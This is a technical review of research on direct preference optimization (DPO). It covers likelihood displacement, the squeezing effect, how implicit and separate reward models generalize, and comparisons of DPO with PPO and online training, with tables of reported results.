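*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the average log-probability of chosen responses while the preference loss decreases. The paper calls this benign if the probability moves to responses that are about as good, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

Earlier researchers attributed the fall in the probability of chosen responses to limited model capacity, the number of training pairs, long responses or the imitation training before DPO. Razin and colleagues tested a case with almost none of these complications. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say in one token whether it agreed. After one pass of imitation training on the preferred tokens, they trained each model with DPO on a single prompt. The table shows the largest fall in the chosen token's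 probability, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of chosen token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 85% → 1% | Yes |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 65% → 44% | yes, Yeah |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 98% → 39% | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 99% → 3% | yes, and Yes after a space |

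The last case is harmless because the model only switched to another spelling of the same answer. In the other three, some probability moved to tokens with a different or opposite meaning, although variants of the chosen word also gained probability. This harmful shift occurred when the chosen and rejected tokens meant nearly the same thing. Results were similar with IPO and with models that had skipped the imitation phase.

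This happens because of how a language model scores tokens. The model represents the text so far as one vector, the hidden embedding, and each token in its vocabulary as another. A token's score is the inner product of the two. Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector.

Suppose the vectors are (−2, 0) for "No", (−3, 1) for "Never" and (2, 0) for "Yes", where the first coordinate represents agreement. Subtracting the vector for "Never" from the vector for "No" gives (1, −1). Moving one unit in that direction changes the scores of "No", "Never" and "Yes" by −2, −4 and +2. The score of "No" rises by 2 relative to "Never", which lowers the loss, but the score of "Yes" rises by 4 relative to "No". Similar words share most of their meaning, so subtracting one vector from the other removes the shared part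 and leaves a difference that can point in almost any direction. The three-response example in the theory lacked this sharing of weights.

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive the CHES score (centered hidden embedding similarity) from the hidden embeddings. They sum the embeddings of each response, take the inner product of the chosen and rejected sums, and subtract the squared norm of the chosen sum. They trained models on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, with scores ranging from low to high across groups. The higher a group's score, the more probability its chosen responses lost, without exception, and in the lowest-scoring group they gained probability. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict the effect. However, the CHES score partly measures response length. Hidden embeddings nearly always have positive inner products with each other,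 so pairs with a long rejected response tend to get high scores.

Razin and colleagues used DPO to make two chat models refuse harmful requests more often, but both models refused less often after training. The models already refused most of these requests. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt, and another model labeled refusals as better. For more than 70% of prompts, both responses were refusals, so a reward model chose between them. On the training prompts, the refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama 3 8B Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma 2B IT.

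Refusal rates fell by similar amounts on training and held-out prompts while the loss improved, so the problem was not a failure to generalize to new prompts. Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected similarity scores raised the refusal rates, which supports the explanation.

### Pushing down an unlikely response

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, trace what happens to many kinds of response during DPO. They focus on how DPO pushes down the probability of rejected responses and how the softmax function spreads the effects of that push. A gradient step that makes one token less likely lowers that token's score and raises every other token's score in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely of the other tokens gets the largest increase.

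Take four possible tokens and apply one such step, with a step size of 1, to the least likely:

| Token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Likeliest | 70% | 80% |
| Second | 20% | 14% |
| Third | 9% | 5.6% |
| Rejected | 1% | 0.2% |

The rejected token loses less than one percentage point, but the most likely token gains ten, nearly all of it from tokens that the step did not target. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. If the same step pushes down the 20% token instead, the most likely token gains about 18 points, 14 of them from the rejected token. This is why they expect fewer side effects from on-policy data, where the model was reasonably likely to write the rejected responses.

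DPO also pushes the chosen response up. If both responses were single tokens after the same prompt, the effects of the two pushes on the scores of all other tokens would cancel exactly. Squeezing therefore cannot explain the "No" and "Never" experiments, so the explanation must lie in the geometry of the token vectors. Longer responses diverge at some point, and from there each push acts on a different context. The effects then reach other responses through shared weights and no longer cancel.

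Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs. For 500 of the prompts, they also tracked the probabilities of responses that DPO never trained on, such as ChatGPT's rephrasings of the chosen and rejected answers. Nearly all the responses they tracked became less likely, but the rephrasings of chosen answers lost probability more slowly than those of rejected answers, so the model had learned something about the preference.

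One way to find where the probability had gone is to take, at each position in a chosen response, the token that the policy considers most likely after the preceding words. The total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes, so the policy had become much more certain of its first choices. Those tokens do not necessarily form an answer that the model would write, so this measurement doesn't show whether the answers got worse.

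Ren and Sutherland got more direct evidence by changing the imitation phase. Before DPO, they trained a model to imitate both the chosen and the rejected responses, so that the rejected ones were no longer unlikely. During DPO, its predictions sharpened more slowly. This model was slightly worse than the ordinary one before DPO, winning 47% of comparisons. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% when ChatGPT was the judge and 60% when Claude was.

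*3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the whole sequence in a small network with four prompts and ten responses. The chosen responses first gained probability and then lost it, and two responses outside the data gained probability. The effect was milder when the chosen and rejected responses both started out fairly likely.

Their explanation is less convincing than the simulation. They conclude that DPO ends up only suppressing rejected responses, because the loss becomes far more sensitive to the rejected response's probability than to the chosen response's as the rejected probability approaches zero. But this imbalance comes from taking the gradient with respect to probabilities. With respect to log-probabilities, the gradients for the two responses always have equal magnitude. Something else must make the chosen response's probability fall, most likely the fact that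 both responses depend on the same model weights.

Later work has mostly confirmed that displacement is common. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) describes it as DPO's tendency to drive the probabilities of both responses toward zero, and cites eleven earlier papers on it. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) found that in Pythia 410M, the probabilities of both responses fell and the model's outputs became more concentrated on high-confidence ones. In *ACPO* (2026), which trains models on images and text, the implicit reward of the chosen responses rose briefly, then fell markedly after step 1,000.

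Two papers qualify this explanation. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) traces squeezing to easy rejected responses, which DPO keeps pushing down too hard even though the loss on them is already small. On this view, preference training itself is sound, and developers could correct the problem by regulating the push. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separated the part of DPO's updates that pushes up preferred responses from the part that pushes down rejected ones, and found that the downward part begins to help outside the training distribution later in the run. It suggests that pushing down rejected responses may be part of why DPO generalizes better than imitation alone.

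Reinforcement learning also lowers the probability of some responses. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the same analysis to GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that replaces its training responses at every iteration. Because the responses are newly sampled, training rarely lowers the probability of one that the policy was already very unlikely to produce. DPO, by contrast, keeps lowering the probability of the same recorded responses, however unlikely they have become.

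### When a fall is normal

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* argues that some fall in the chosen responses' probability is to be expected. Developers often train the reference policy to imitate the chosen responses before DPO begins. If the imitation succeeds, the chosen responses resemble samples from the reference policy, and their average log-ratio is approximately

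average of log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x) over responses from π₀ = −KL(π₀ ‖ π)

The policy's average log-ratio to the reference policy, measured on responses sampled from the reference policy, is zero at the start of training and negative for any other policy, including a better one. If the reference policy splits evenly between two responses and training changes the split to 80/20, the average is −0.22, even if the favored response is much better.

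The paper checked this against the win rates of its summarization models. As held-out chosen responses lost probability, win rates first rose and then dipped, much as they did when plotted against the usual KL divergence. No fixed drop in log probability marked the point where win rates began to decline.

The argument holds for the average, but it does not cover everything Razin and colleagues found. It depends on a reference policy that closely matches the chosen responses, and they also saw displacement in models without an imitation phase. It also does not predict where the probability goes, which determines whether the model shifts toward a new spelling of "Yes" or toward a compliant answer to a harmful request.

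A fall in a response's probability can correct an earlier error. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) proves, under its assumptions, that a gradient step raises a response's probability when its true chance of winning is higher than the current policy implies, and lowers it when the true chance is lower. If a response wins 70% of its comparisons but the policy's implicit rewards imply 90%, the step should lower its probability.

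A fall in the chosen responses' probability is a more serious warning in some tasks than in others. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) compared 16 DPO configurations for agents that operate customer-service software. One overfitted so badly that its score on banking tasks fell to 0.01. Checking that the chosen responses' implicit reward was still positive was the best way to choose a checkpoint, better than using margin or accuracy. The fall probably matters less in summarization because a post has many acceptable summaries. A bank transfer has few correct commands, so probability lost by a correct command is likely to go to a wrong one.

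### How well the log predicts quality

Loss and implicit-reward accuracy are poor predictors of win rate. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* compared both with win rates judged by GPT-4 across its summarization runs. For DPO, accuracy had little or no correlation with win rate. IPO showed a weak positive correlation, but only because larger models both fit the data better and wrote better summaries. The correlation disappeared among models of the same size. Loss predicted win rate no better than accuracy did.

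In a single training pass with Pythia 2.8B, Chen and colleagues found that ranking accuracy and win rate first rose together. As the model's weights moved further from their starting point, ranking accuracy kept rising while win rate fell. Held-out loss was still improving at that stage, so the usual test for overfitting did not detect the fall in win rate.

*Preference learning made easy* (2025) gives examples in which one policy has both a lower DPO loss and a lower win rate than another, even when the true preferences are known. This can happen because the win rate depends on how often people prefer the policy's own responses, whereas the DPO loss depends on how well the policy predicts choices between recorded responses.

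Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test so far in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*. They trained Qwen3 models of five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, with 10 to 18 combinations of learning rate and β per size, and scored each resulting model on eleven benchmarks. Across all sizes, the rank correlation between low held-out loss and good benchmark results was 0.14. On average, the run with the lowest held-out loss fell short of the best run by 53% of the gap between the worst run and the best.

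Part of the trouble is that the loss depends directly on β. A margin of 10 nats gives a loss of 0.64 at β = 0.01 and 0.51 at β = 0.04, although the policy may be identical. Mahadik and colleagues therefore also compared runs with equal β. The correlation then ranged from −0.67 for the smallest model to 0.67 for the largest. Accuracy on the training pairs doesn't have this problem with β, but it was no more dependable:

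| Model size | Correlation of training accuracy with benchmark results |
|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.95 |
| 1.7B | 1.00 |
| 4B | −0.23 |
| 8B | −0.40 |
| 14B | 0.11 |

Each of these figures comes from a few learning rates and one random seed per run, so the exact values mean little. At 0.6B, the two judges that scored the chat benchmarks also disagreed about which runs were best. Even so, the larger models showed no consistent relationship, which agrees with the earlier results on summarization.

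The individual readings therefore support different conclusions:

| Reading | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|
| Held-out loss rises while training loss falls | Overfitting, though perhaps only overconfidence |
| Held-out accuracy falls while training accuracy rises | Overfitting that has made the model's preferences less accurate |
| Training accuracy near 100%, or margins that keep growing | A close fit to the labels, with or without harm |
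| Chosen responses lose probability | Ambiguous without knowing which responses gain it |
| Low ranking accuracy | Mainly the reference policy's initial preferences |

A model can get worse even when its log shows none of these signs. In the invented example at the start of this section, 84% of the late policy's answers are neither the chosen nor the rejected response, and the log would be the same whether those answers were excellent or useless. An ordinary DPO log doesn't score the policy's new responses, whereas an RLHF log includes their reward model scores, though these may be too high.

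Researchers can judge new responses before training ends. In Mahadik and colleagues' experiments, benchmark results after about 30% of a run gave a similar ranking of configurations to the final results, with correlations between 0.63 and 0.90.

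## Comparisons of DPO and reward-model training on the same data

DPO and a separate reward model can start from the same language model and learn from the same preference pairs with the same loss. Researchers have compared how accurately each learned reward predicts new preferences and how good the final policies' answers are. The accuracy comparison is more informative about overfitting because it excludes RLHF's second stage, which adds new responses and more computation.

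### Accuracy on unfamiliar comparisons

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained both kinds of reward from Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B. Each run used pairs from Helpful and Harmless, UltraFeedback, or Chatbot Arena, a website where volunteers compare two chatbots' answers. The researchers measured accuracy on held-out pairs from the same source and on five other datasets. The table averages their results over the three training sets.

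| Starting model | Same source, implicit reward | Same source, separate reward model | Other sources, implicit reward | Other sources, separate reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 73.4% | 74.5% | 60.3% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 7B | 78.8% | 77.8% | 66.1% | 67.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 77.8% | 77.6% | 64.1% | 67.3% |

On preference pairs from the same source as the training data, separate reward models and DPO's implicit rewards both averaged about 77% accuracy. On pairs from other sources, accuracy fell by about 10 points for the separate reward models and about 13 points for the implicit rewards. The separate reward model was more accurate on other sources in all nine combinations of starting model and training set, by 1.0 to 4.9 points.

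A standard held-out test would therefore miss this difference. The separate reward models' 10-point drop also matters, because the policy trained in RLHF's second stage can exploit a reward model's errors.

Using Gemma 2B, Lin and colleagues also varied the prompts and the responses separately. One test switched the prompts from Reddit posts to news articles but kept the same group of labelers. Another kept the prompts and used new responses written by Llama 3 8B. The implicit reward was less accurate than the separate reward model in both tests.

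There were exceptions when Gemma 2B was trained on Chatbot Arena. Its implicit reward was about a point more accurate than the separate reward model on two of the five other datasets. On RewardBench, a set of difficult comparisons covering chat, safety and reasoning, the implicit reward scored 60.1% and the separate reward model 56.3%. With the other two training sets, the separate reward model led on RewardBench by about 6 and 7 points.

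The DPO model was trained for two passes through the data, and the reward model for one pass at five times the learning rate. Lin and colleagues chose these settings based on accuracy on held-out pairs from the same source as the training data, so other settings might narrow the gap on unfamiliar data.

The difference carried over to the trained policies. After training Gemma 2B with DPO on UltraFeedback, Lin and colleagues had it write eight responses to each prompt in a new set. They then used either a separate reward model or DPO's implicit reward to choose the best and worst responses as a new preference pair. Two rounds of DPO on these pairs raised the model's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 from 10.1% to 13.9% with the separate reward model, but only to 11.1% with the implicit reward. The procedure was otherwise the same, so the choice of reward is the most likely cause.

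### Surface tokens or meaning

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trace the gap to how each reward is computed. A separate reward model takes the hidden embedding that the network produces after reading the whole response, and multiplies it by a learned vector of weights. If training changes only those weights, one step on a pair changes the reward of a new response in proportion to

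⟨h(new), h(chosen) − h(rejected)⟩

where h is the hidden embedding and the brackets denote an inner product. Language models tend to give similar embeddings to texts with similar meanings, so a paraphrase of the chosen response should gain reward too.

The implicit reward is a sum over individual tokens. Suppose a prompt asks whether the model agrees with a statement, and the policy answers "Yes" 40% of the time, "Sure" 30%, "No" 20% and "Nope" 10%. A small DPO step on "Yes" over "No" raises the score of "Yes" by 0.1 and lowers that of "No" by 0.1. If the hidden embeddings stay fixed, the log-probabilities change as follows:

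| Token | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|
| Yes | +0.08 |
| No | −0.12 |
| Sure | −0.02 |
| Nope | −0.02 |

"Sure" becomes slightly less likely, although it means the same as "Yes". "Nope" changes by the same amount, so the implicit reward still does not distinguish agreement from disagreement. Razin and colleagues prove that, for one-token responses with fixed embeddings, the implicit reward can reach perfect accuracy on its training pairs and still have exactly 50% accuracy on tokens it has not seen. A separate reward model can rank those tokens correctly if the embeddings are well organized.

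In longer responses, the implicit reward of a paraphrase can move in the wrong direction. This tends to happen when two tokens are each likely in the other's context, as with interchangeable words.

The researchers tested this on prompts that ask a model whether it agrees with a statement. They wrote four responses that agreed, which were always the chosen ones, and four that disagreed. Both kinds of reward ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the separate reward models were 100% accurate, while the implicit rewards were about 2% accurate, below the 50% expected from guessing. This is an extreme case because the training data contained only eight different responses.

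A broader experiment used six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, trained on either UltraFeedback or RewardMATH, a dataset of correct and incorrect solutions to math problems.

| Training data | Test pairs | Separate reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same source | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Same source, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
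| RewardMATH | Same source | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics from RewardBench | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Of the comparisons between the two methods, this one bears most directly on overfitting. In the RewardMATH results, which are the clearest, DPO's implicit reward is nearly perfect on held-out pairs from its own source but close to chance on mathematics from another source. It has learned features of the recorded solutions that do not determine whether a solution is correct.

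This account does not explain why implicit rewards trained on UltraFeedback did 10 points better on mathematics and code, and Razin and colleagues leave that question for later work. Lin and colleagues found the opposite for Gemma 2B trained on UltraFeedback, where the separate reward model scored 83.0% on RewardBench's reasoning questions and the implicit reward scored 71.7%. Their implicit rewards reached 75% to 82% on held-out UltraFeedback pairs, well above the 65% in the table. The size of the gap, and sometimes its direction, therefore seems to depend on the models and training settings.

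An alternative explanation is that a DPO model's implicit reward may score responses less accurately because the same model must also generate them. Generating a correct response is often harder than recognizing one.

Razin and colleagues prove that a policy's implicit reward can rank responses accurately even if the policy rarely generates correct ones. For the implicit reward to score every correct response above every incorrect one by a margin of δ, the probability of generating a correct response needs to rise by at most a factor of e^(δ/β), which is about 3,000 when δ = 0.8 and β = 0.1. A policy that initially answered correctly once in a trillion attempts could then rank every correct response above every incorrect one while still answering correctly only about three times in a billion.

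They confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start, and are easy to check but hard to find. After training Pythia 1B on correct and incorrect routes, the implicit reward was 99.3% accurate on new networks, against 98.0% for a separate reward model. The DPO-trained model still could not produce a single correct route. Further tests ruled out two other explanations, namely the implicit reward's use of embeddings from partway through a response and its comparison with the reference policy.

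### DPO and PPO policies in 2024

Much of the case for PPO over DPO comes from two 2024 studies. In one, Xu and colleagues proved a theorem about the two methods' solutions that favored RLHF, and trained Llama 2 7B with each method on the Helpful and Harmless dialogues. GPT-4 preferred the PPO model's answers in 42% of comparisons and the DPO model's in 30%, with 28% ties. This comparison did not test whether DPO had overfitted.

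In the safety experiments, the starting model had learned to imitate answers from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, so its responses were quite different from those in the safety comparisons. Xu and colleagues narrowed this gap either by training the model to imitate the safe responses from the preference dataset before DPO, or by having the model write new responses for a learned reward model to label. They also removed some of the pairs. In the table, helpfulness is a score relative to a publicly released model.

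| Training | Safe responses | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after imitating safe responses | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| Also removing pairs with two unsafe responses | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| Also removing pairs with two safe responses | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Four rounds of DPO on the model's own responses | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |
| PPO after imitating safe responses | 99.6% | 4.47 |

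DPO's result rose 40 points from its first value to 95.8%. Extra imitation to narrow the gap accounted for 16 of those points. The rest came from removing pairs, which changes what the model learns from the labels. When both responses in a pair are unsafe, for example, DPO still raises the odds of one relative to the other. Training on the model's own responses raised safety to PPO's level, but helpfulness remained far below PPO's.

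PPO reached 99.5% from the same mismatched starting model. This fits the theory that DPO depends more than PPO on how well the recorded responses cover what the policy may write, but it is not evidence of overfitting in the textbook sense.

PPO's advantage was larger in programming. On CodeContests, a set of competition problems, PPO raised the share of problems that Code Llama 34B solved from 15.2% to 22.4%, while DPO reduced it to zero. After one pass through the training data, the DPO-trained model wrote many meaningless fragments of code. But PPO's reward came from running each program on test cases, so there was no learned reward model to exploit, and the comparison cannot show how RLHF's reward overoptimization compares with DPO's failure. The DPO collapse is still informative because it happened with correct labels and little training.

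PPO's success in programming also took careful tuning. On APPS, another programming benchmark, the same model solved 38.6% of the introductory problems before PPO and 18.0% after a basic version of it. Rescaling the learning signal, using larger batches and slowly updating the reference policy toward the trained one raised this to 44.4%. On dialogue, the same changes made little difference. Even the basic version scored 0.706 on an independent reward model, compared with 0.611 for DPO.

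Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran a better-controlled comparison in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They trained Tülu 2 13B with DPO and with PPO on five preference datasets, giving both methods the same pairs and taking PPO's prompts from those pairs. They scored the models on eleven benchmarks.

| Skill | PPO minus DPO, average (points) | Range over the five datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | −0.1 | −0.4 to +0.7 |
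| Reasoning | +1.3 | −1.0 to +5.4 |
| Coding | +2.9 | +0.5 to +6.6 |
| Truthfulness | −2.5 | −8.0 to +2.2 |
| Safety | +2.3 | −0.7 to +12.1 |
| Following instructions | +0.1 | −1.1 to +1.6 |
| Overall | +0.7 | +0.1 to +1.2 |

PPO's overall lead is consistent but small. Its advantage in safety comes entirely from the Chatbot Arena data, where DPO's safety score fell from 91.8 to 67.3 while PPO's fell only to 79.4. Without that dataset, DPO would be slightly ahead. Coding is the only skill in which PPO won on every dataset.

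The choice of data affected performance far more than the choice of method. DPO's overall score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets. The best results came from UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 had rated several aspects of each response separately.

Better reward models improved PPO's results only slightly. Replacing the 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one nearly doubled the gain from best-of-16 sampling, from 5.8 to 10.3 points. After PPO, however, the policy's overall score rose only from 62.2 to 62.8, mostly because of gains in school mathematics. The reward model with the highest accuracy on RewardBench, 79.8%, produced a slightly worse policy than one with 61.0%. So a reward model's accuracy on recorded comparisons predicts the final policy's quality no more reliably than DPO's accuracy does.

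Ivison and colleagues also saw signs of reward overoptimization. Longer PPO training kept improving results on AlpacaEval, which a language model judges, while scores on mathematics and on following exact instructions fell. PPO could use a weaker KL penalty with the larger reward model, consistent with the finding from simulated-judge experiments that larger reward models delay the decline.

### Training on new responses with the same loss

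PPO and DPO differ in both their algorithm and their source of responses. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) isolated the effect of the source by using the IPO loss both offline and online. The offline policy learned from recorded preference pairs. The online policy learned from pairs of responses it generated during training, and a preference model trained on the same recorded pairs chose the preferred response in each.

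On all four datasets, quality rose and then fell as either policy moved away from its starting point. New responses raised the peak but did not prevent overoptimization. The online policy was generally better at equal KL divergence. Tuning is unlikely to explain the gap, since the researchers used one group of settings for online training but pooled the results of many for offline training.

Tang and colleagues then tested possible reasons for the gap:

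- **Variety.** Online training may cover a wider range of responses, but this did not convincingly explain its advantage.
- **Quality of the recorded responses.** Offline training may suffer when the recorded responses are poor. This did not explain the gap either.
- **The type of loss.** The gap persisted with a loss that does not contrast two responses.
- **Model size.** Larger policies did not close the gap.
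- **Ability to judge.** Offline policies were better than online policies at picking the preferred response in a pair, yet they wrote worse responses.

The result on judging counts against the simplest overfitting explanation, that offline policies write badly because they learned the preferences badly. Across the experiments, judging accuracy had little correlation with writing quality. Lin and colleagues' finding is compatible with this because they compared DPO with a separate reward model, not an online policy.

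### Why a reward model could help when it adds no information

The online advantage is puzzling because the reward model learns only from the recorded pairs, and the policy's new responses add no human judgments. Under the data processing inequality from information theory, processing data can lose information about its source but cannot add any, so DPO, which uses the pairs directly, should be at no disadvantage.

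Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, investigate this puzzle. Their proofs agree with earlier theory that DPO and RLHF are equivalent under ideal conditions. To see what happens in practice, they compared ordinary DPO with online DPO on Reddit summaries. For each prompt, the current model wrote 25 summaries, and a reward model trained on the original pairs picked the best and worst as a new pair. Both methods used the same loss, settings and starting model. A later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* reports how often GPT-4o preferred the results to human-written summaries:

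| Training | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| DPO, one pass | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| DPO, two passes | 52.2% | – |
| Online DPO from the starting model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO after ordinary DPO | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Online DPO from the starting model used the same number of training steps as one pass of ordinary DPO, but did about 6 points better with both models. A second pass of ordinary DPO made up less than half of that difference. Since online DPO is not PPO, the result concerns the reward model and the new responses, not reinforcement-learning algorithms.

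One explanation came from Song et al. (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*. They argue that offline methods need recorded pairs with better coverage, and propose a version of DPO that also measures the KL penalty on the policy's own responses. It outperforms ordinary DPO. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes, but they note that such a penalty does not completely close the gap, and that their own experiments used the same regularizer for both methods. They also tested three other explanations:

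| Explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| More samples make a good policy easier to find | Nearly tripling the amount of data for online DPO | Almost no improvement |
| Reward models make better use of varied data | Training both methods only on pairs written by the starting model | Online DPO still improved the ordinary DPO model |
| Reward models generalize better | Best-of-n sampling with each kind of reward | Confirmed, but the cause remained open |

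When the preference pairs came from the starting model, online DPO from that same model only matched ordinary DPO. Both methods learned from the same kind of response and differed only in their labels, which came from a reward model for online DPO and from GPT-4o for ordinary DPO. The extra improvement came from responses written by the model that DPO had already improved.

Swamy and colleagues favor the explanation that judging is easier to learn than writing. A simple rule may be enough to recognize a good summary, while the policy that writes one must choose well at every token. Neural networks often learn simple functions from fewer examples, so the reward model can learn a simple rule first. Although the reward model adds no information about preferences, it lets the second stage consider only policies that are optimal for some simple rule, while DPO has to search among all policies.

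This resembles Shi and colleagues' argument that a policy has to represent the value of partial responses. It also explains how two methods with the same theoretical optimum can give different results from limited data.

If the explanation is right, the online advantage should disappear when judging is no easier than writing. Swamy and colleagues tried two such tasks. In the first, the model wrote two-word summaries, which require almost no planning, and online DPO improved the win rate by only about 1 point. In the second, they replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, a score that counts how many words of a human-written summary appear in the same order in the model's summary. Judging then requires knowing the human summary, and anyone who knows it can copy it. Online DPO gave no improvement on this task. A second pass of ordinary DPO helped slightly, so there was still room to improve.

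These results support the explanation, but other explanations can also fit them. ROUGE-L measures exact word matches, so an implicit reward that depends on surface tokens should be less disadvantaged on that metric. The two-word experiment also changed the source of the data, because GPT-4o both wrote and ranked the summaries.

Razin and colleagues agree that the difference between judging and writing may help explain why RLHF policies do better. Their Hamiltonian experiment shows only that this difference does not explain why implicit rewards are less accurate. Swamy and colleagues count that lower accuracy as evidence for their explanation, so the experiment weakens this part of their case.

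When Swamy and colleagues trained on smaller and smaller fractions of the comparisons, online DPO stayed 10 to 12 points ahead of offline DPO. If offline DPO were losing mainly because it memorized its pairs, its deficit should grow as the dataset shrinks, unless the reward model suffered equally. The steady gap suggests that memorization is not the main cause. By their own explanation, the gap should vanish with enough data, but the experiments showed no sign of this.

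### Prompts, compute and later comparisons

Unlike ordinary DPO, PPO can use prompts for which nobody has compared responses. This did not cause PPO's lead in Ivison and colleagues' main comparison, where both methods used the same prompts. Adding mathematics and coding prompts slightly lowered the overall score of the Tülu 2 models. Extra prompts helped in one narrow case, when the reward model had 70 billion parameters and the prompts came from the training set of a school mathematics benchmark. The score on that benchmark rose from 46% to 62%.

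The effect of compute is harder to separate from that of the training method. The review *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) estimates that PPO uses four to eight times as much compute as DPO. Swamy and colleagues matched the number of training steps, but online DPO also required generating 25 summaries per prompt and training a reward model. Tang and colleagues matched KL divergence instead of compute. Giving DPO the same amount of compute would not necessarily help it, because extra passes over the same pairs can make its answers worse. It might be fairer to spend the extra budget on more preference comparisons.

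The review recommends PPO when the preference data have limited coverage, and it cites improvements of 8% from better data and 2.5% from PPO. Both figures are the largest gains Ivison and colleagues found in particular skills. PPO's average lead over DPO was 0.7 points, so the 2.5% figure exaggerates its typical effect. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026) still relies on studies from 2024 for its judgment that well-tuned PPO can match or beat DPO on difficult tasks.

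Those studies used models such as Llama 2, which are far weaker than current ones, so the size of the gap may have changed. Ono and colleagues' 2026 experiments also used small models, and which method did better depended on when training stopped. That is a reason to be cautious about any comparison based on a single score.

Newer methods raise the same problem of fair comparison. *DDO-RM* (2026) introduces a method that uses a reward model to improve a policy, and tests it against DPO. The paper acknowledges that the two methods don't have equal information, because DPO has no separate reward model. It recommends testing the new method against PPO with the same reward model, prompts and number of generated responses.

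## Experiments that change the labels, the loss or the sampling

Comparisons of DPO with PPO usually change the algorithm, the source of the responses and the amount of compute together. An experiment that changes only one part of DPO training gives clearer evidence about why quality declines. For example, if wrong labels cause the decline, correcting for them should reduce it. But many remedies also keep the policy closer to the reference policy, which a larger β or a shorter run can do too. A remedy is therefore better evidence about the cause if it beats DPO with a well-tuned β, or gives better answers than DPO at the same KL divergence from the reference policy.

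### Wrong labels and overconfident labels

A label can favor the worse response. Even a correct label can mislead DPO, because a single vote looks like unanimous agreement.

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) added known amounts of noise to preference data for summarization and dialogue. Raising the noise rate by 10 percentage points could lower the win rate by 30 percentage points. DPO's performance can also decline without wrong labels, as it did in Ackermann and colleagues' experiments, where a reward model labeled every pair without random errors.

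Label smoothing deals with overconfidence. It assumes that each label is wrong with probability ε and trains on both possible labels in that proportion:

smoothed loss = −(1 − ε) log σ(β · margin) − ε log σ(−β · margin)

The derivative with respect to the margin is β · [σ(β · margin) − (1 − ε)]. It is zero when the predicted probability of the label is 1 − ε, which gives

target margin = log [(1 − ε) / ε] / β

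With ε = 0.1 and β = 0.1, smoothing gives the margin a finite but large target of log 9 / 0.1, or about 22 nats. If the margin grows past that, training narrows it again. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives the same relation for a pair whose true preference probability is known. If that probability is 90%, the ideal policy multiplies the reference policy's odds by 9^(1/β), or about 3.5 billion at β = 0.1.

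Smoothing also doesn't identify which labels are wrong. A flipped label on an isolated pair still moves the margin 22 nats in the wrong direction. If the network pools many similar pairs, smoothing can count the noise twice. For example, if everyone prefers one kind of response and 10% of the labels are wrong, ordinary DPO settles at a predicted probability of 90%, while the smoothed version settles at 82%.

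Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) correct for the flips instead, in *Provably Robust DPO*. Let L₁ be the DPO loss for the recorded label and L₂ the loss for the opposite label. Their loss is

corrected loss = [(1 − ε) · L₁ − ε · L₂] / (1 − 2ε)

At ε = 0.1, the corrected losses for nine correct labels and one wrong label on the same pair add up to ten times the DPO loss for a correct label, because the terms for the wrong answer cancel. But when a pair is labelled only once, the correction makes overconfidence worse. DPO's gradient on the margin shrinks to zero as the margin grows, while the corrected loss's gradient always stays above a quarter of DPO's initial value.

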